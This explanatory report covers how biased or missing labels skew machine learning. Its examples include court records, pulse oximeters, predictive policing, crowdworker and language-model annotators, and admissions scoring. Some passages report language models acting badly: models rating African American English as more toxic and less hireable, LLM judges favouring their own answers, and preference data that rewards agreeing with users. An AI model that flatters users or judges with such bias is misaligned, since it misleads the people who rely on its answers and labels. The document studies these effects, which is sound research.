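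Developers can handle the missing outcomes in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption about the judge. Counting the detained defendants as people who would have returned gives 12%, but assumes that the judge jailed only people who posed no risk. Leaving them out gives 20%, and assumes that the judge's choices had nothing to do with risk. A more careful developer might train a model on the released defendants and use it to predict outcomes for the rest. This method assumes that released and detained people with identical files carry the same risk, which is false if the judge used information not in the file.

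Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 whose families came to court, and 6 of them fail to return. If 16 of the 40 detained defendants would also have failed to return, the true rate is 22%, but a model trained on the released defendants predicts 10%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the detained defendants would still have no outcomes.

Selection can also make a group look safer because judges treat it more harshly. Suppose the risk of missing court is spread evenly between 0% and 40% in two groups, and a judge can rank defendants perfectly by risk. The judge releases the safest 80% of group A but only the safest 50% of group B. The average risk among those released is 16% in A and 10% in B, although it is 20% in each group as a whole. If the model lacks the information the judge used, it will predict lower risk for members of group B. As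 in the violent-crime data, the skew runs opposite to what one would expect from knowing only which group the system treats worse.

Medical tests raise the same problem. Adebamowo and colleagues point out that a patient may be labelled negative only because they were never tested. If developers treat untested people as healthy, a group that doctors test less will look healthier than it is. Using only tested patients fixes this only if doctors choose whom to test at random, which they usually do not. If they test the people who seem most ill, the disease rate among tested patients will be higher than the rate in the whole group.

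Developers often handle missing test results poorly. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a paper on blood tests in patients with sepsis, cites a 2017 review of 107 risk prediction tools based on health records. Forty-nine of the tools did not account for missing data. Developers commonly fill in a normal value for a test that nobody ordered, assuming that a doctor would have ordered it if something had seemed wrong. That assumption is least reliable for patients whom doctors don't monitor closely.

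The evaluator's first step is to identify who had no chance of receiving one of the possible labels. Where outside knowledge of how the labels arose is weak, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for whatever the data leave undetermined. In the court example, an analyst could assume that 20%, 30% or 50% of the detained defendants would have missed court, which gives overall rates of 20%, 24% and 32%. If a decision about the tool changes within that range, the records are not enough to support that decision. Better evidence would have to come from people the usual decision would have excluded. For example, a bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants with low scores.

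### Instruments that err by group

A device can produce biased labels even when everyone has equal access to it. A pulse oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through a finger and compares how much of each the blood absorbs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Health Service in England gave pulse oximeters to patients to use at home. Its guidance told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower.

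*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the oximeter models from that programme on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. Staff took readings just before drawing arterial blood, which gave a far more reliable measurement of oxygen. The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies relied on patients' race or on colour charts.

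Oximeter readings averaged between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, depending on the oximeter model. This difference had a large effect on who appeared to need help. When the blood sample showed oxygen of 92% or lower, the oximeter still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for those with lighter skin. False alarms were less common for patients with darker skin.

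A small shift matters this much because many readings lie close to the threshold. Suppose that patients whose true level is 92% have readings that average 93%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After rounding to whole numbers, about 16% of readings will be above 94%. If the average rises by 1.5 points, half will be above 94%.

The choice of device also made a large difference. The best device missed fewer cases on darker skin than the worst one missed on lighter skin. All five tended to read too high when oxygen was low. The patients were on ventilators in intensive care, so the exact error rates may not apply to people at home with milder illness. But each reading was compared with a blood sample, so the difference by skin tone is hard to attribute to anything other than the devices.

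A developer who planned to use these readings as labels for low oxygen could easily miss the skew in the labels if they saw only an average error of one point. They need to know how the instrument compares with a more accurate one in each group, near the threshold where the label changes.

Regulators have recognised the problem but acted slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a non-binding draft marked "Not for implementation", recommends how manufacturers should test their devices, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the proposed criteria without major changes. It said it would generally take no more than 30 days to review new labelling for a device with good clinical data across skin tones. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, 21 months after publication,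 and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year.

### Predictions that steer the next labels

A model can also influence the records its developers later use to retrain it. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then find crimes in the places they visit, and those crimes enter the data for the next round of predictions.

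Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B. The police have 100 patrols a day, and each has a 10% chance of recording a crime wherever it goes. If they divide the patrols in proportion to the record, 60 go to A and record 6 crimes on average, while 40 go to B and record 4. The new records have the same 60/40 split as the old ones. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, A gains an average of 10 recorded crimes a day and B gains none.

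| Day | Recorded crimes in A and B, patrols in proportion | Recorded crimes in A and B, all patrols to the higher record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 (60% in A) | 60 and 40 (60% in A) |
| 10 | 120 and 80 (60% in A) | 160 and 40 (80% in A) |
| 100 | 660 and 440 (60% in A) | 1,060 and 40 (96% in A) |

Under the proportional rule, the false difference stays the same on average. But after 100 days it is based on 1,100 recorded crimes instead of 100, so an analyst would have much more confidence in it.

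*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the proportional rule using a Pólya urn, a model from probability theory. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. The colour of the ball drawn determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, and otherwise it goes back alone.

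When the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. With 60 red balls and 40 others at the start, the final share averages 60%, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 69%. The police could therefore collect data indefinitely without learning that the crime rates are equal.

Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B eventually receives all the patrols. With such a small difference, however, the drift is extremely slow. If chance is ignored, the number of crimes recorded in A grows in proportion to the number recorded in B raised to the power 10/11. Starting from 50 recorded crimes in each district, B's share would reach 60% after about 7,200 recorded crimes, but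 90% only after more than a trillion. When crime rates differ only slightly, an early error that persists is therefore a more practical concern than one district receiving all the patrols.

The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California. They started with records of 609 and 379 past incidents and used estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

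This work built on a 2016 study by Lum and Isaac, who simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction system, against drug crime in Oakland. In PredPol's model, each crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. Lum and Isaac compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from public health data, and found that it would repeatedly send police back to the same places. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) notes that these were predominantly Black neighbourhoods. Both studies simulated what officers would find, so they show how a feedback loop could arise but don't measure how much it changed policing in any real city.

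Police data also includes reports from residents, who call about burglaries and assaults whether or not an officer is nearby. These calls weaken the loop considerably. For the districts with 10% and 11% crime rates, the formula derived by Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6% of patrols, instead of all of them, when residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight. The correct share is 52.4%. In the Oakland simulations, where the areas differed more, adding residents' reports also reduced the error but did not remove it.

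This reply depends on residents of both districts reporting crime at the same rate. If the districts have equal crime and patrols discover it at the same rate in each, but residents of A make 60% of the reports, the same model settles on sending 60% of patrols to A. The patrols don't correct the bias in residents' reports, because their discoveries are divided between the districts in the same proportion as the patrols. The New York complaints show how much reporting can vary between neighbourhoods, although they are about potholes and rats rather than crime.

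Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the software unchanged. The police discard some records of the crimes that officers discover, and discard a larger share where patrols are more likely to go. In the example, A receives 60% of the patrols, so the police drop 60% of the crimes discovered there and keep 2.4 of the 6 found each day. In B, they drop 40% and keep 2.4 of the 4. The new data show equal crime in A and B, and the old 60/40 record gradually loses its influence. When the researchers applied this method to PredPol in simulations, its predictions fluctuated around the correct split.

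The correction works only if a patrol is equally likely to find a given crime in either district, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail otherwise. The police must also know how likely they were to patrol each place. An evaluator who suspects a feedback loop should therefore ask whether earlier predictions affected where the police patrolled, and whether they logged their patrols, including those that found nothing.

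## How human and machine annotators skew labels

Many labels record a judgement rather than an event. An annotator, either a person or a language model, reads a post or an answer and decides how to label it. That decision can be biased, as a diagnosis can, but there is seldom an independent test to check it against. Evaluators therefore have to consider who the annotators were, what they knew and what question they were answering.

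### Dialect and offensive language

Social media companies find abusive posts with classifiers trained on posts that crowdworkers have labelled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that is common among Black Americans. The higher this estimate, the more often annotators had labelled the tweet offensive (correlation 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

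These correlations do not prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection started from a list of terms used in hate speech, so its tweets in the dialect may have been unusually offensive. But a classifier trained on that collection also made errors in the same direction. Of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it classified as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed this disparity, since accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). It was probably higher because most of those tweets had the label "offensive" and the classifier rarely got those wrong.

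Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied only what annotators were told about the tweets. They collected five annotations of each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, using different workers each time. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also learned its likely dialect, and others were prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

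| What annotators knew | Could offend someone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%, so the labels clearly depended on more than the text. It is less clear which condition produced the most accurate labels, because three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced.

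Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, later trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same racial bias in all of them. The annotators' race may not explain this bias. When Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, white and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative annotators rated such posts as somewhat more offensive than liberal ones did.

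Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to remove the dialect bias. The evidence is limited because only 13% of the 641 participants were Black and only five of the 15 posts were in the dialect. Group membership did seem to matter in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which collected emotion labels for tweets. Annotators from the community that uses the dialect reported more of every emotion except disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets with many features of the dialect.

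Classifiers can make similar mistakes even when every label is correct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites work by Dixon and colleagues, who found that words for identities become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. Developers can fix this by adding harmless examples that use these words, but that would not help with biased labels.

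### Why more votes may not help

Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one. This works well when each annotator is usually right and their mistakes are unrelated. If each of five annotators independently mislabels a certain kind of text 60% of the time, however, the majority is wrong 68% of the time:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five annotators are wrong. Adding annotators makes the result worse.

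| Error rate of each annotator | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 25 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Majority voting can widen a gap in error rates between groups. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of harmless posts in standard English and 60% of those in a dialect, the gap is 50 percentage points with one annotator, 67 with five and 85 with 25.

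Voting can also fail when each annotator is right more often than not. Suppose 40% of harmless tweets in a dialect contain a word that every annotator mistakes for an insult. The majority will be wrong about those tweets whether there are five annotators or 500. The annotators will also agree perfectly, so a developer who judged the labels by agreement would think they were excellent.

Dawid–Skene aggregation, published in 1979, gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable, and it does not need reference labels. In its usual form, the algorithm starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. It then estimates how often each annotator applies the label "offensive" to offensive items and to harmless ones, and uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is offensive. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

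Suppose a careful annotator labels 90% of offensive items and 10% of harmless ones "offensive", while two careless annotators each do so for 60% of offensive items and 40% of harmless ones. If the careless pair call an item offensive and the careful annotator disagrees, the three votes together multiply the odds that it is offensive by 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or 0.25. If the odds were even before the votes, the probability that the item is offensive falls from 50% to 20%, so the careful annotator outweighs the other two.

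The method assumes that annotators' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed. Suppose five annotators label 100 tweets, of which 50 are offensive and 50 are harmless. All five recognise the offensive ones, but four also mistake the same 20 harmless dialect tweets for insults. The fifth, who speaks the dialect, makes no mistakes. The majority labels 70 tweets offensive, and judged against those labels, the four look perfect while the fifth seems to miss 20 of the 70. The method then gives less weight to the fifth annotator and assigns the wrong labels a probability close to 1. Under its assumption, the wrong labels explain the votes better than the right ones, because four annotators with unrelated errors would almost never make the same 20 mistakes.

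Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky argue in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases* that methods for noisy labels typically do not account for false beliefs shared by several annotators, although stereotypes make such beliefs plausible. They rank annotators by bias using a small set of reference labels.

Working conditions might also give annotators a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing work could change which answers raters favour. This is still a hypothesis, and most public evidence of such strain is about content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

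### Length, confidence and agreement in preference labels

Raters who compare chatbot answers tend to choose longer ones, but the tendency can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, and that the two could not be told apart by length alone. Choosing the longer answer can also be right, since it may contain something useful that the shorter one leaves out. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that features such as length partly indicate quality, which makes it hard to tell from preference data whether a feature matters in itself.

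Experts' votes can also be a doubtful label for safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 700 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the votes than harmlessness and accuracy did. This does not show that the clinicians were biased, because clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer. The model they preferred most received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while a model near the bottom of the ranking failed in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same cases, so this contrast is only suggestive.

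Preferences can still contain a lot of information about quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to produce work at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. When practising lawyers compared the work in pairs, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended one, compared with 0.15 when they scored each piece against a detailed list of criteria. The levels were created by varying the prompts, so the lawyers may have responded partly to superficial differences between the versions.

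There is less direct evidence that raters favour confident answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is about how much people rely on such answers, not how they vote. Elhassan and colleagues mention confident wording as a reason a weaker answer might win, but do not include it among the surface features they analyse.

Researchers have studied agreement with the user more closely. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. They had the language model GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. Each feature φ took the value 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it, if either did. A regression then estimated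 a weight α for each feature:

P(first answer preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

Each weight in the regression measures how much a feature affects a rater's vote when the other features are equal. No feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out votes correctly, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

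Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user's claim does not warrant agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore classified users' claims as well as the answers, using a language model whose classifications matched human ones about 92% of the time. They calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives this difference in percentage points for hh-rlhf and two other collections.

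| Users' claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On hh-rlhf, raters' preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, which makes Sharma and colleagues' finding less worrying than it first appears. On Chatbot Arena, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference depends partly on the raters' role. The hh-rlhf raters were crowdworkers who imagined that they had written the request, while Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users of an open website. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences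 in values. The collections also contain different claims and answers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the raters' role, but it does show that a preference for flattery is not a fixed property of human raters.

### Whether raters had a preference at all

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, so a preference label may not record a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request with much the same meaning. Across three pairs of harmful requests with equivalent meanings, the same person's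 ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

Such inconsistency does not appear to be random, so averaging over many raters may not remove most of it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

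These results show that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but they don't show that the consistent annotators are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model. The data are ratings of single items, and the researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

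### Language models as annotators

Developers and social scientists increasingly use language models to label text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations on 35 short texts, each with the same content written in both standard American English and African American English. All 19 models were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by 77 percentage points on average. Eighteen were more likely to call it toxic, and the average increase across all 19 was 9 percentage points.

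The two versions have the same content, so their toxicity labels should not differ. The larger gap, in professionalism labels, might be defended on the grounds that "professional" partly means "in standard English". Almost all the models err in the same direction, so a majority vote among them would keep the bias, as it does with people.

Törnberg also warns that comparing machine labels with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal these effects. A small sample may contain too few texts in the dialect, and human labels can have the same bias, as the labels on the tweets did.

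Testing for a well-known bias can also give false reassurance. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid the opposite bias. But when the cue was dialect, all 19 rated the African American English version as less hireable, by about 30 points on average. An audit that only swapped names on job applications would have missed the dialect bias.

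Researchers who use such labels can reach false conclusions about people. Suppose two online communities are equally toxic, but a model labels 10% of posts toxic in one and 19% in the other because of dialect. A researcher would conclude that the second community is more toxic. As with the missed diagnoses, a larger sample would not correct the mistake. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in reward models, which matched human preferences less accurately for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream white English, by 4% on average.

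Language models that compare answers, often called judges, are also biased by the answers' form. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, researchers showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. When assessing overall quality, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4%. Developers can fairly easily turn this position bias into random label noise by randomising the order, so that it no longer favours any kind of answer.

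Length is harder to deal with because it is a property of the answer itself. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than humans did, but two smaller models favoured them slightly less than humans did.

Judges may also favour their own answers over equally good ones from other models. Training a new model on a judge's verdicts could then teach it the judge's style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that, in medical evaluation, this self-preference was weaker when a model's answers to clinical questions were longer than usual, but stronger when its conversations were longer than usual. Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference, but not errors that most models share.

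### When disagreement is an error

Annotators can disagree because some are wrong or because they have different values. If a developer keeps only the majority's label, both kinds of disagreement are lost. Suppose a fifth of readers belong to the group that a post is about, and all of them find it offensive, while only a quarter of other readers do. Then 40% of readers find it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive" even though everyone in the targeted group objects. Recording the 40% keeps more information, but a post that 40% of each group found offensive would have the same figure. To tell the two posts apart, the developer needs to keep the individual votes and know something about who cast them.

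Sap and colleagues (2021) argue that a majority vote is inadequate for labeling offensive language. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51). Whether those ratings are errors depends on what the label is meant to measure. They are probably wrong if it is meant to capture whether a post would hurt Black readers. But if it is meant to capture how American readers in general react, the ratings are accurate data, and removing them would bias the label.

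*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and having the authority to decide how a model should behave. OpenAI's researchers chose the first role for InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In that role, disagreement with the designers is an error. If annotators have authority as representatives of the public, the same screening excludes people whose views should count. Screening also makes agreement among the remaining annotators weak evidence that the labels are right, because the designers selected annotators who agreed with them.

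Asking the same person again can help separate real differences of view from careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing their order, since someone with a settled view should give similar answers each time. These checks cannot detect prejudice or different understandings of the question, because both can produce consistent answers. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

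Asking annotators a more specific question can make their labels less ambiguous. In the first experiment on dialect, annotators were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them, so a label of "offensive" is hard to interpret without knowing how the question was worded. *ModelCitizens* (2025) asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets, and collected six annotations per post, balanced between members of that group and outsiders. Developers can then see whether members and outsiders disagree before deciding whose answers to use.

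## How label bias carries into a trained predictor

How skewed a predictor becomes depends on its inputs as well as its labels. In the disease example with groups A and B, a predictor could reproduce all of the false difference of six percentage points or none of it, depending on whether its inputs revealed a patient's group. Isley and colleagues derived a formula for this dependence, which evaluators can use to estimate the skew before anyone uses the predictor.

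Let B be the error in a label, so that Y′ = Y + B. A predictor trained on plenty of data outputs the average label among cases with the same inputs X, and that average has two parts:

E[Y′|X] = E[Y|X] + E[B|X].

The first part is what the model would have predicted from true labels, and the second is the average label error among such cases. Suppose the labels are scores for university applicants, with an average error of e_m for men and e_w for women, and that the error depends on nothing else about the applicant. If a share p of the applicants with inputs X are men, then

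E[B|X] = p·e_m + (1 − p)·e_w = e_w + (e_m − e_w)·p.

Now take one application and write two versions of it, identical except that one seems to come from a man and the other from a woman. Social scientists send pairs like this to employers to test for discrimination. Isley and colleagues define a model's bias as its score for the male version minus its score for the female version, averaged over all applications. The lone e_w is the same in both versions and cancels, which leaves

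bias of the trained model = bias with true labels + (e_m − e_w) × Δp.

Here Δp is the average rise in p when the signs of gender change from female to male. If the inputs contain no such signs, Δp is 0 and this kind of label error adds nothing to the model's bias. If the inputs clearly identify gender, Δp is close to 1 and the whole difference carries over to the model.

The same algebra applies when an evaluator can't alter the inputs, as with chest X-rays, and instead compares the average p among members of one group with the average among members of the other. In the disease example, the labels are too low by 2 points in group A and by 8 points in group B. Suppose the inputs only hint at the group, so that the average probability of belonging to A is 0.65 for A's members and 0.35 for B's. The predictor then gives average risks of 15.9% and 14.1%, a gap of 1.8 points instead of the 6 points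 in the labels. The overall average is still 15% when the true rate is 20%, so hiding the group spreads the error across both groups but leaves the average error unchanged.

### An experiment with admissions scores

Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and made biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b from women's, so the average label error differed by 2b between the groups.

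They converted each applicant's résumé, essays, reference letters and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. They left out the recorded gender and fitted a linear model to the embeddings, which had about 1,000 numbers per applicant. Another model, trained to predict gender from the embeddings, did so almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that, given a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman, it would rank the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time.

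The researchers then used language models to write male and female versions of the résumés, essays and letters, changing names, pronouns, titles, family roles and memberships such as fraternities. They estimated Δp at 0.91. When they trained the model on the original scores, it favoured women by 0.64 points. The formula therefore gives

bias = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91.

At b = 1 this is −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.18 points in favour of men. The −0.64 has a margin of ±0.56, so the total could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7. The two effects cancel when b is about 0.35, and at b = 2.5 the model favours men by 3.91 points, more than half the width of the range that contains most applicants. The bias the researchers measured in the trained models broadly followed the formula as b increased.

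A gap in average scores can have a disproportionate effect on who gets a place. When Isley and colleagues admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, the share of women fell almost to zero at b = 2.5. The true scores of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men had replaced more qualified women. As a rough calculation, if equal numbers of men and women apply and predicted scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of 1.18 points reduces women from half of the top fifth to about 30%, and a gap of 3.91 points reduces them to about 3%.

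An evaluator can estimate Δp without reference labels, because the estimate requires only the inputs and each person's recorded group. The difference in label error has to come from outside evidence, and where that evidence is weak, the evaluator can try a range of values. With a Δp of 0.91, a suspected difference of 0.5 to 2 points in the labels would add 0.46 to 1.82 points to the model's bias.

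AUC cannot substitute for Δp. With a different embedding model, the AUC for gender was nearly as high, at 98.2%, but Δp was only 0.67. At b = 1, the labels would add 1.34 points instead of 1.82.

The formula also assumes that the label error depends only on the group, which is often false. In another version of the experiment, Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. Models that used only criteria chosen with the admissions staff showed almost no bias between male and female versions of an application. But as the score advantage grew, the models selected weaker groups of applicants, because the criteria included an applicant's major and the models learned to overvalue it. A low result from the formula therefore rules out only one of the ways biased labels can cause harm.

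### Why removing names and pronouns is not enough

Deleting the explicit signs of gender, the obvious way to reduce Δp, does not remove all information about gender. After Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and gendered words with neutral ones, a model could still predict gender from embeddings of the edited documents with an AUC of 81.3%.

Gender remained predictable because it correlates with many ordinary facts in an application. An engineering degree makes it somewhat more likely that the applicant is a man, and a model can combine hundreds of such weak clues. An editor could delete these clues too, but many, such as the degree, are also legitimate evidence about the applicant.

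For two groups of equal size with bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 81% roughly corresponds to the 0.65 and 0.35 in the disease example. With those values and b = 1, the labels would still raise the average man's prediction by about 0.6 points relative to the average woman's.

Comparing male and female versions will not detect this remaining bias, because redaction makes the two versions identical. Any model gives them the same score, so the measured bias is zero. An evaluator who relies on redaction should also check how well the redacted inputs predict the group among real applicants.

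The same problem appears in tabular data. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues predicted people's gender from 13 features in census records with an AUC of 0.93. Removing the feature most strongly correlated with gender lowered the AUC only to 0.87. It was still 0.78 after they had removed six features, and fell to 0.57 when they removed a seventh.

### When missing features look like biased labels

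The admissions model favoured women by 0.64 points even when its labels were the original scores. Isley and colleagues found little sign that this was because admissions officers favour women. After adjusting for the officers' criteria, they found a difference of 0.17 points between men's and women's scores (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). Models with a broader set of features, including more about applicants' past academic performance, also showed almost no bias.

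They think the embeddings missed something that is relevant to the scores and correlated with gender. Suppose officers give two points for public service, which 60% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants have done, but the inputs don't include it. Accurate scores will then average 0.4 points higher for women than for men with the same inputs. A model that can infer gender will learn to add those 0.4 points to women's scores, so changing the name on an application will change its score.

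Biased labels and missing features can both make a trained model favour one group. If an evaluator finds that a model favours men by 1.18 points, the formula can't separate the two causes, because it is one equation with two unknowns. The labels might favour men by two points while missing features favour women by 0.64, or the labels might be fair and missing features might account for the whole gap.

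Adding the suspected missing feature to the model can help show whether the gender gap comes from that omission or from biased labels. If the labels are accurate and the model has data on who has done public service, gender adds no further information about that service, so the gap should shrink. A gap caused by label errors that depend only on gender would remain. The test covers only features that someone has thought of and recorded, so a remaining gap doesn't prove that the labels are biased.

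Amazon's experimental hiring tool is a disputed case. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the company had trained models on résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to particular terms, but could not be sure the models would not discriminate in other ways. It later disbanded the team. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

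People usually blame the gender bias in Amazon's résumé-screening model on biased hiring decisions in its training data. Isley and colleagues point out that fair decisions could have led to the same result if the résumés left out something that mattered for the job and was correlated with gender. They have no data from Amazon to test this possibility.

The published facts fit both explanations. Most of the résumés came from men, but this does not settle the question, because a company can receive few applications from women and still judge them fairly. Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which suggests that the models had learned little about ability. The labels, the inputs or both could be the cause. To tell them apart, someone would need to know exactly which label the models predicted and how the people Amazon hired later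 performed.

### Medical images that reveal or hide the group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, found a similar dependence on how well the inputs reveal the group. They studied eleven combinations of an image collection and a patient characteristic. The AUC for predicting the characteristic from the images ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

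For each combination, they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them against the original labels. In the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. In combinations with an AUC above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

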